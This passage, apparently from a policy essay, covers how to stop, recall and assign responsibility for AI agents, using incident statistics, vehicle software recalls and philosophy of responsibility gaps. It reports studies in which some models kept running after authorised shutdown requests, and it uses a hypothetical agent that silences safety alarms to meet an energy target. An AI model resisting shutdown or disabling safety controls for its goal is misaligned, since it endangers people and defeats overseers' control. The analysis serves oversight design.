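In most of the other 241 incidents, people stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Built-in technical stops, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the remaining 32.

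Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the systems that kept running, and found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In 506, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal power to require their use. For example, American courts relied for years on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although researchers had documented its errors and racial bias. No institution had the job of suspending it. In the remaining 126 cases, somebody would first have had to build the technology to stop the system.

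### Why the pattern reverses for agents

The totals and percentages that Perez reports give this breakdown by type of system:

| Type of system | Stopped | Available stop not used | Authority missing | Technology missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 | 883 |
| Helps a person decide | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 | 210 |
| Agentic | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 | 120 |
| All | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 | 1,213 |

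Technology was missing in 30 cases involving agentic systems and authority in 5, while for non-agentic systems authority was missing far more often than technology.

The kind of harm probably explains much of this. A platform can take down a fake video hours after someone posts it, and often the only obstacle is that no law requires it to. A car or a robot can injure someone within seconds, so the machine has to detect the danger itself. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, and the driver died. "Missing technology" can therefore mean that a system, like this car, was able to stop but had no reliable way to detect the hazard.

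The reversal is weaker evidence about software agents than it first appears, because only 6 of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved them, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Perez also had not planned this comparison, and the two models' answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

Another result in the table may matter more for the law. In 47 of the 120 agentic incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, compared with 35 in which authority or technology was missing. The building agent would probably belong in the first group. On day 34 its provider could have cut off its access to the alarms, but left it running. A legal duty to use existing controls might have prevented the poisoning.

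### How far to trust the figures

In 80% of incidents, the two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores are 0.46 and 0.32, although this scale tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The main finding still looks solid, because nothing stopped the system in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically.

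The database includes only reported incidents. If an engineer notices a fault and switches off an agent before it hurts anyone, the case is unlikely to appear there, so the true share of harmful systems that people stop is probably higher than 20%.

One coding rule also favours the "legal" category. It classed harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority, on the ground that victims mainly lack a legal way to have the material removed. One could argue instead that the gap is technical because platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. To test the choice, Perez reversed the classification of the 78 cases that the rule had settled after a disagreement, which lowered the share of missing authority from 80% to between 68% and 77%.

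That test may be too weak, because the models also applied the rule themselves. Both models cited it in their reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, authority would be missing in only 41% of the 632 cases. The claim that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem therefore depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes. The rule can't have distorted the figures for agents much, because only five agentic cases were in the legal category.

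### Six places to halt an agent

An agent consists of a model and a program that runs it. The model can generate an instruction to send an email, but the program, which is ordinary software, sends the email from an account it can access. Someone trying to stop the agent can therefore close the account, which prevents the program from sending the email whatever the model generates.

An agent's model and its program often run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, but none of them stops everything.

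| Place | Who usually controls it | What can carry on after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The task, through another tool or channel |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program and any actions under way |
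| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Use of chips that a company already owns |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems |

Suppose the building agent's provider bought its model from another company and runs the agent on a rented cloud server. If the model company cuts off access, the agent can't generate new instructions, but a command it has already sent to a fan may still take effect. If the cloud company shuts down the server, the provider could restart the agent on another one. Cutting the electricity is the crudest option and may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

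Stopping the agent at any of these places also does not undo the messages it sent, the payments it made or the records it changed. The most dangerous remaining effect for the tenants would be a silenced alarm. If the agent silenced it on day 20, it stays silent after the agent stops, until somebody turns it back on.

None of the forty sets of AI rules that Perez surveyed covers the servers, chips or power supply that a deployed agent runs on. Export controls can restrict who buys advanced chips, but not what the buyers do with them. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews permission. A regulator could then halt an agent by letting the permission expire. But whoever controlled renewal would have enormous power, and withholding it could stop every program on the chip unless the chip could tell them apart.

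Agents can also pass work to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tracking every process an agent has started or delegated, so that all of them can be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face exposed another weak point, the channel OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages. Perez found no rule that covers that channel.

Stopping an agent completely may require several companies to act together. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and internet service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The EU's AI Act does oblige companies to notify one another and take certain measures, but Perez points out that it does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

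In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), some models carried on after an authorised request to stop in roughly 1% to 4% of tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that such evidence falls far short of showing that shutdown will become catastrophically difficult. But even a 1% failure rate would leave about four of the 400 building agents running, so a reliable stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez would base it on controls that the agent cannot alter or disable. Biyani and colleagues also found that some models stopped in response to unauthorised requests, which is a reason to check stop commands without the agent's involvement.

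### What a recall can reach

The AI Act counts disabling a system as a recall, but how much that achieves depends on who holds the copy.

The provider of a hosted model can recall it by ending access, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. This reaches every customer at once, but the provider still has to decide what to recall. Recalling only the building agent would leave its model available to other agents, which might also tend to silence alarms. Recalling the model would also disable agents that had caused no trouble. Different companies may have to make these two decisions.

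Some customers run a licensed copy on their own computers. Unless the provider has built in a way to disable that copy, it needs the customer's help to shut it down. The provider may be able to revoke the licence, which would make further use unlawful but would not stop the copy from running. Where California's AI Transparency Act requires the provider to revoke a licence, the state's Attorney General can seek an injunction against a customer who keeps using the system.

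Proving that a customer has deleted its copy is harder. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete models it had developed using customers' biometric data. A 2024 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photographs collected for its facial-recognition system and any models derived from them. Both orders relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Weights are easy to copy, and Perez adds that further training can make a copy hard to recognise. To get better proof, a regulator would need the power and expertise to inspect the company's computers.

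A recall cannot reach every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a determined user can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), users have also retrained numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. A correction designed for the original model may not work on these versions.

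An authority could still reduce the number of copies in use by targeting companies that many users depend on. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in the *Google Spain* case in 2014. A man complained that searches for his name led to a twelve-year-old newspaper notice about a matter long resolved. The court held that a search engine may have to remove such links even if the newspaper can lawfully keep the notice online. An equivalent order about a dangerous model would go to the platforms that distribute its weights and the cloud companies that run it. Perez found no such power over distribution platforms in any of the forty sets of rules. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down modified versions of their models, but only versions under their control.

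Recalling an agent can sometimes work even when recalling its model fails. If the building agent ran on an open-weight model but the agent's seller still managed the software, the seller could disable the agent in all 400 buildings. Other copies of the model would still exist, but none would control these buildings' alarms.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine suddenly can injure the people around it. An escalator that stops abruptly may throw its riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority has used a gradual "glide stop" when there is no emergency. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. On modern British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can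 continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

The building agent could cause similar trouble if someone stopped it halfway through a task. If it had closed one air vent and was about to open another, stopping it then could leave both closed. An agent moving a hospital's records might leave some in neither the old system nor the new one.

Shutting down a machine can also make it dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it. The train therefore also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air brakes slowly lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded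 with orders on how to secure unattended trains.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define one. For the building agent, a useful definition would include at least these conditions:

1. No command from the agent is still waiting to take effect.
2. Every fan, vent and alarm works without the agent.
3. Someone has reversed any dangerous changes, starting with silenced alarms.
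4. The logs and the agent's settings are intact.
5. The agent cannot restart until an authorised person allows it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a technical "pause" that would meet part of this list. It saves the point an agent has reached so the agent can continue from there later. The pause can also have a time limit, after which the agent resumes automatically. This may be convenient for a routine check, but it would be a poor response to a silenced alarm, because an agent suspended on a Friday evening could be running again before anyone had investigated.

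Safety suspensions of AI agents should stay in force until someone has shown that it is safe to lift them. London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898. Its staff could warn a driver by placing a small explosive charge on the rail. If the charge went off and no other signal followed, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal. Some suspensions will turn out to be mistakes, so there also needs to be a way to lift them. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends safe procedures for resuming an agent's work in such cases.

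### Timed shutdown drills

In most recorded incidents nothing stopped the system, so the record cannot show how quickly a company could stop a software agent. Timed drills could measure this. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 already requires developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version or turn off its features, and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. A drill would show whether those estimates were right.

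The building agent's provider could hold a shutdown drill at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning its engineers. Staff would stand by in the buildings in case the ordinary controls failed. An observer would measure the time until the last agent stopped and the last command took effect, then check that the alarms worked and the logs survived. The drill should include the model provider and the cloud company, since a plan that works inside one firm may fail when it needs another firm's help.

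The observer should report failures as well as average times. Stopping the agent in 396 of 400 buildings would be a 99% success rate but would leave four buildings exposed. One successful drill would prove little, since even 20 successes in 20 independent drills would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Drills would also test whether people use the controls they have. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons. When another rider became trapped in the same escalator in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove the campaign worked, but they suggest a stop button helps little if people don't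 think to press it.

Regulators would need these results from many providers, along with reports of real stops that prevented harm. If most providers could halt their agents safely within minutes, lawmakers could concentrate on who must give the order and when. Otherwise, the law would have to require working controls before release, because by the time of an order on day 34, it would be too late to build them.

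## Do recalls work when the remedy is a software update?

Shutdown drills would show whether a company can stop an agent, but most customers will want the agent repaired and returned to use. The best evidence on such repairs comes from self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance. Like agents, these cars run software that acts in the world, and American law has long required vehicle makers to deal with defects after sale. The makers' record therefore tests the claim that continuing duties change what makers do.

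### The American recall rule

American courts have mostly left recalls to legislatures and regulators, and Congress has set recall rules for vehicles. A maker that learns of a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), normally within five working days of determining that the defect exists. It must also notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge. These duties apply even if nobody has been hurt, and they don't require proof that the maker was careless.

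If NHTSA suspects a defect that the maker has not reported, it can investigate, demand documents and eventually order a recall. It rarely orders one, because makers usually file a "voluntary" recall first, often while an investigation is open. The filing must describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. NHTSA can later open an inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate.

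Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. At the time of the Cruise crash described below, companies had to report the most serious of these crashes within a day and send a fuller report within ten days.

### Tesla's update to two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on October 16, 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and Tesla filed a recall eight weeks later, on December 12.

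Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla disputed NHTSA's findings but conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update meant to keep drivers attentive. According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, received the update. Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely come close to that rate.

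The update was easy to install, but it may not have fixed the defect. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query on the same defect. The agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). It had also tested the update with the car's driver-monitoring camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings started. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of attempting "the least possible remedy."

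The test is better evidence than the crashes because it compared the same warnings before and after the update, though only with the camera covered. Twenty crashes among two million cars could be consistent with a large improvement, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion in the two and a half years since it opened the query.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

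On October 2, 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash, but the taxi tried to do so with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and its ten-day reports to NHTSA, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that the video California regulators first received ended when the taxi first stopped. About three weeks after the crash, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide. In November, Cruise disclosed the dragging to NHTSA and recalled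 all 950 of its cars for a software update.

The federal recall came after a state agency had used its power over permits to get the cars off California's roads. Cruise's driverless service never returned, so there is no record of ordinary driving that could show whether the update worked.

The financial penalties were modest. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 (SFist, 2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, but maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. It also had to meet NHTSA every quarter and report traffic violations and all software updates for two years, and NHTSA could extend these requirements for a third year. That November Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month. Losing the permits probably hurt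 Cruise far more than the fines, because it could not run its driverless service in San Francisco without them.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, owns its whole fleet. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. When a Waymo car had stopped for a bus, the new software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and made it drive on.

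Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses, and here that aim overrode the duty to wait. A routine update triggered this behaviour, which is very close to goal-directed misbehaviour. Most of the 2025 dates below are from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
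| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Further incidents occur in Austin, Texas |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to decide on a fix, and 56 to install it everywhere. Its engineers found the cause while looking into a rise in such incidents, but NHTSA was already investigating when the committee met. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo would have moved as quickly without that pressure.

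Waymo had updated every car 15 days before its board decided on a recall, so the recall did not cause the repair. But it did put Waymo's timeline on the public record and give NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was still crossing. The district counted five after Waymo told it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. It asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading, and complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", GovTech reported.

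Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet found that the fix was inadequate, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board is still investigating the Austin incidents.

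### Working out whether a fix worked

The fix could have sharply reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the twelve months after, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. In that case, the fix would have prevented most violations but not all of them.

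A proper comparison would divide the number of incidents by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. Outsiders can't calculate this rate because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo's figure has weaknesses too, because a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

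It would be even harder to tell whether a fix to the building agent had worked. Suppose its provider had sent out a patch on day 34, after three reports. If the patch did nothing and reports kept arriving at the same average rate, the provider would expect about 1.24 more by day 48. There would still be a 29% chance of receiving none, so two weeks without a report would be weak evidence that the patch had worked. That chance would fall to 5% after about 34 days.

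Tenants should not have to bear the risk while the provider waits for data. A better method is to recreate the conflict on purpose, as NHTSA did when it covered Tesla's camera. The provider could run the patched agent in a simulated building where an alarm interferes with the energy target, and repeat the test hundreds of times with different equipment. Someone other than the provider should choose some of those tests, because a company tends to test for failures it already expects.

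### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo has acted much faster when restricting its cars than when repairing them. On April 20, 2026, an empty car slowed down at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, then drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company restricted all 3,791 affected cars that day, keeping them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Its board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo was still developing the final repair when it filed the report in May.

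The freeway recalls show the weakness of letting a company decide when to lift its own restrictions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restriction after making some operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

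In November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country.

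On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision, and Waymo had finished the update on November 6. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on that remedy on November 20. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

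The DMV's order was narrower than the American government's order to Anthropic in June. It covered only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, so Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. It also left the decision about restarting to someone other than the company.

### Did the duty change what companies did?

Tesla provides the clearest evidence that pressure from a regulator worked. The company updated two million cars after a regulator with the power to order a recall pressed it to, even though it disputed the basis for the defect. But if Koopman is right, the same pressure can lead a company to do just enough to end an investigation. The recall query is meant to prevent this, but it is a weak deterrent if it stays open for years.

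Cruise's conduct suggests that a duty to report achieves little if the company leaves out the most important fact. The later fines may make other companies more careful. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The rule is meant to produce this behaviour, but one case can't show that the Cruise penalties caused it.

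Waymo's record is the hardest to interpret. It monitors its cars, restricts them quickly and repairs them within weeks, but it also has strong commercial reasons to do so, since it could lose permits and passengers after an accident. A fair test would compare it with a similar company that had no recall duties, but none operates in the United States. The evidence supports the modest claim that continuing duties get updates installed and put defects on the public record. The evidence that the updates cure the defects is much weaker.

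### Is "recall" the wrong word?

Some people object that calling an update a recall misleads the public, and Electrek puts the word in quotation marks when it writes about Tesla's update. The term does cause confusion. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* wrongly reported that the recall had removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road. The cars stayed in service, and Waymo had already updated all of them. An earlier Waymo recall, filed in May 2025, concerned software that the company had begun replacing six months before.

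"Recall" is a poor word for a software update, but that does not justify dropping the duty to file one. A company has to file only when it corrects a safety defect, so it can change its route planning or screen colours without filing. If updates did not count as recalls, Waymo could have fixed the school-bus fault without publishing how it arose, and NHTSA would have had no recall remedy to examine afterwards.

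A clearer label would solve most of the problem. The notice could use the heading "safety defect corrected by software update" and state whether the vehicles remain in use. The federal form already has a separate advisory telling owners not to drive. The EU AI Act's definition of a recall is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, and most of Waymo's recalls would count only as corrective action under the Act.

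### What carries over to AI agents

Waymo did not have to trace or notify any owners because it owned all the cars. The provider of a hosted agent is in much the same position. The provider can restrict the agent everywhere within a day and take longer to repair it. It should also test every update for dangers the old version did not have, since Waymo's school-bus fault appeared only after a new release.

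A different lesson from Tesla's recall applies to agents that people are supposed to supervise. The defect was that the car's controls made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention, so Tesla could not just blame inattentive drivers. A regulator could find the same kind of defect in an agent whose provider tells managers to watch it but designs it so that few of them will.

Other features of driving have no close equivalent for general-purpose agents. A robotaxi has one defined task, and traffic law defines what counts as a failure at a stopped school bus. The same agent may manage a building and answer emails, following instructions written by each customer. A patch that works in one setting may fail in another, and regulators would first have to agree on which actions count as failures.

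Vehicle regulators also have powers and expertise that few authorities have for AI agents. NHTSA receives mandatory crash reports and can test a car itself, and the California DMV can withhold a permit. Even so, NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus fix almost a year after the company finished installing it.

The biggest difference may be who can see a failure. Waymo's cars passed school buses in public, so a school district could count the incidents itself and dispute the company's account. When the building agent silences an alarm, the tenants hear nothing, and the provider's logs may be the only record. Unless outsiders can inspect those logs, only the provider could check whether a patch had worked.

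## Do continuing duties move the responsibility gap from design to operation?

If the provider's logs are the only record of what the building agent did, the provider has little excuse for not reading them. Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody is responsible for a learning machine's conduct when nobody could predict or control it, but they had in mind makers who had largely given up control of the machine. The provider of a hosted agent retains more control, and if the law also requires it to monitor the agent and respond to reports, much of the responsibility gap may disappear.

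Perhaps nobody could have foreseen at release that the agent would silence a ventilation alarm to save energy. On day 20, a manager reports that it has done so. The provider now knows about the problem and can cut off the agent's access to the alarms. If the provider does nothing, it is at fault in much the same way as a landlord who hears about a loose stair and doesn't repair it. The landlord is to blame even if nobody knows why the stair came loose, and the same is true of the provider if nobody understands the model.

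Responsibility can be legal or moral, and a person or company often has one without the other. Legal liability obliges someone to pay compensation or a penalty, while people deserve moral blame only if they did wrong and have no good excuse. A blameless provider may have to pay under strict liability. An engineer who ignored a report may deserve blame but never face a lawsuit, because claimants usually sue the company. A moral responsibility gap can therefore remain when someone is legally liable for the harm but no one deserves blame for it.

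The argument works well for harm that follows a clear report. It works less well for harm that occurs before any report or during a reasonable response, harm from copies nobody controls, and harm that the person with the duty had no real chance to prevent.

### Harm before the first report

Suppose the agent had poisoned someone on day 10. A duty to act on reports would not have helped, so the victim would have to base a claim on the design. If reasonable testing would have exposed the danger, the provider was at fault and there is no gap. If no reasonable test would have found it, nobody is to blame. The EU's Product Liability Directive could still make the provider pay, unless national law allows the development risks defence. In an American court, the victim would have to prove that the agent was defective when sold, and might get nothing.

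For moral blame, then, the gap shrinks but doesn't close. It still covers harm done before the first report, but no longer covers everything the agent does afterwards. How much it shrinks depends on how broadly people interpret the report. Suppose the provider blocks access to the alarms and the agent then saves energy by making a gas sensor less sensitive. If the report showed only that the agent silences alarms, this is a new and unforeseen danger, and a resourceful agent could produce a long series of them. If the report showed that the agent disables safety equipment that interferes with its energy target, the provider should have expected something similar.

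The broader reading is better because the conflict with the target makes the behaviour likely to recur. But it has limits, since this provider can't tell what to fix from a report that some AI agent broke a rule.

Some philosophers think society can accept a few harms for which nobody is to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided that its makers keep the risk of failure as low as technically feasible and minimise the risk to each person.

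Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some of these gaps are acceptable, but they reply that builders have settled standards of reasonable care, while people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. Reports from agents in use could help settle that disagreement. A provider also designs next year's agent knowing what it learned from this year's, so the design-stage gap should narrow over time.

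### Tigard's denial that there is a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, if responsibility can be traced to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, there is still no gap, because a machine is not a suitable target for blame and the demand to blame someone has no basis. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap.

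In a related article, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), Tigard writes that there are often good reasons not to let humans "off the hook", so he is not trying to excuse AI companies. Someone may also choose to take responsibility for harm that was not their fault. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, recount his comparison of AI systems with dogs that bite. People already hold one another accountable for animals that act unpredictably and can't answer for themselves, and they can likewise demand that the people behind an AI system do better in future.

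A similar problem arose in the law on dog bites. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knew that a dog was dangerous was liable for its bites even without proof of carelessness. Owners often knew because the dog had bitten someone before, so the first victim could go without compensation. Many American states have since passed statutes that make owners pay for the first bite too. A duty to act on reports resembles the older rule, and the EU Directive's strict liability resembles the statutes.

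Tigard's argument is persuasive about blame. If nobody did anything wrong, it is a mistake to keep looking for a culprit. But someone poisoned on day 10 still has medical bills and is owed an explanation. The law has to decide who bears the loss, whether philosophers call the situation a gap or bad luck.

### Harm during a reasonable response

Suppose instead that the provider starts work on a restriction as soon as it reads the first report. The work takes two days, and the agent poisons a tenant on day 21. On the earlier cost figures, one report justified the restriction but not a full suspension, so the provider was probably not negligent.

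Matthias's argument doesn't fit this case, because the provider knew about the danger and could have stopped the agent altogether. It decided that two more days of risk were acceptable. That decision may have been sensible, but the tenant can reasonably ask the provider to explain it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a form of responsibility that fits this situation, called "strict moral answerability". People who set an agent to work had an earlier chance to take precautions, so they must answer for what it does. As with strict liability, this holds even if they were not at fault, but they owe an explanation and not necessarily money. Strict moral answerability would also apply to the harm on day 10.

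The gap for blame therefore shrinks to the time a careful company needs to respond, which depends partly on the design. Waymo could restrict its cars within a day but needed weeks to repair them. A provider that never built a way to remove just one of its agent's permissions might have to choose between shutting the agent down completely and leaving it dangerous for weeks. If the agent poisoned someone during those weeks, the fault would lie in the design, even though the provider's engineers may have worked as fast as they could.

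The response can itself cause harm, for example if a sudden shutdown leaves air vents closed. Perez argues that the rules on stopping AI must also settle who is responsible when someone stops a system wrongly or too late. Without such rules, an engineer might hesitate to stop a system for fear of blame.

### Harm from copies nobody controls

Even if the developer of an open-weight model responds to the first report with a corrected version and a warning, an old copy may still poison a tenant on day 48. It would be unfair to blame the developer for not switching that copy off.

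When the developer cannot control an agent after release, somebody else usually can. For example, a property company that downloads a model and builds its own agent controls that agent, so it is at fault if it ignores the developer's warning. In this case responsibility moves from the developer to the operator, which is fair if the company received the warning and could understand it.

The gap is widest for a copy that nobody is looking after, such as an agent that someone set up on a server and forgot. A cloud company could shut it down, but only if it knew the agent was there and dangerous. Otherwise a continuing duty achieves nothing, and the gap moves from operation back to the decision to release, where the question is whether the developer should have published the weights.

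### Duties without the means to meet them

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. News coverage focused on human error. But the clogged pipe that started the accident had caused trouble for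 weeks, and the plant's managers, who knew about it and could have shut the reactor down, chose to keep it running. The operators lacked the information and authority they needed.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots' response stalled the aircraft. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American headlines focused on the pilots.

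In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, according to an article in the Harvard JOLT Digest. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash, so some of the blame may have been fair, but the driver had not chosen to disable the automatic braking.

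Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, though she warns that one can influence the other. In many American states, juries divide damages according to each party's share of the fault. A provider may therefore pay less if it persuades the jury that a building manager should have been watching.

The most likely crumple zone in the building agent's case is the manager of the poisoned tenant's building. The manager could not hear the silenced alarm, and nobody passed on the three reports, which came from elsewhere. But the provider's terms may say that customers must supervise the agent at all times, and after the poisoning this manager is the person on the scene.

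Melanie Fink, who studies European law, describes the same problem in public authorities. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports her warning that officials may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the understanding or time to influence them. She calls this setting the human up for failure. She also says that putting a human in the loop should not be an excuse to reduce other safeguards.

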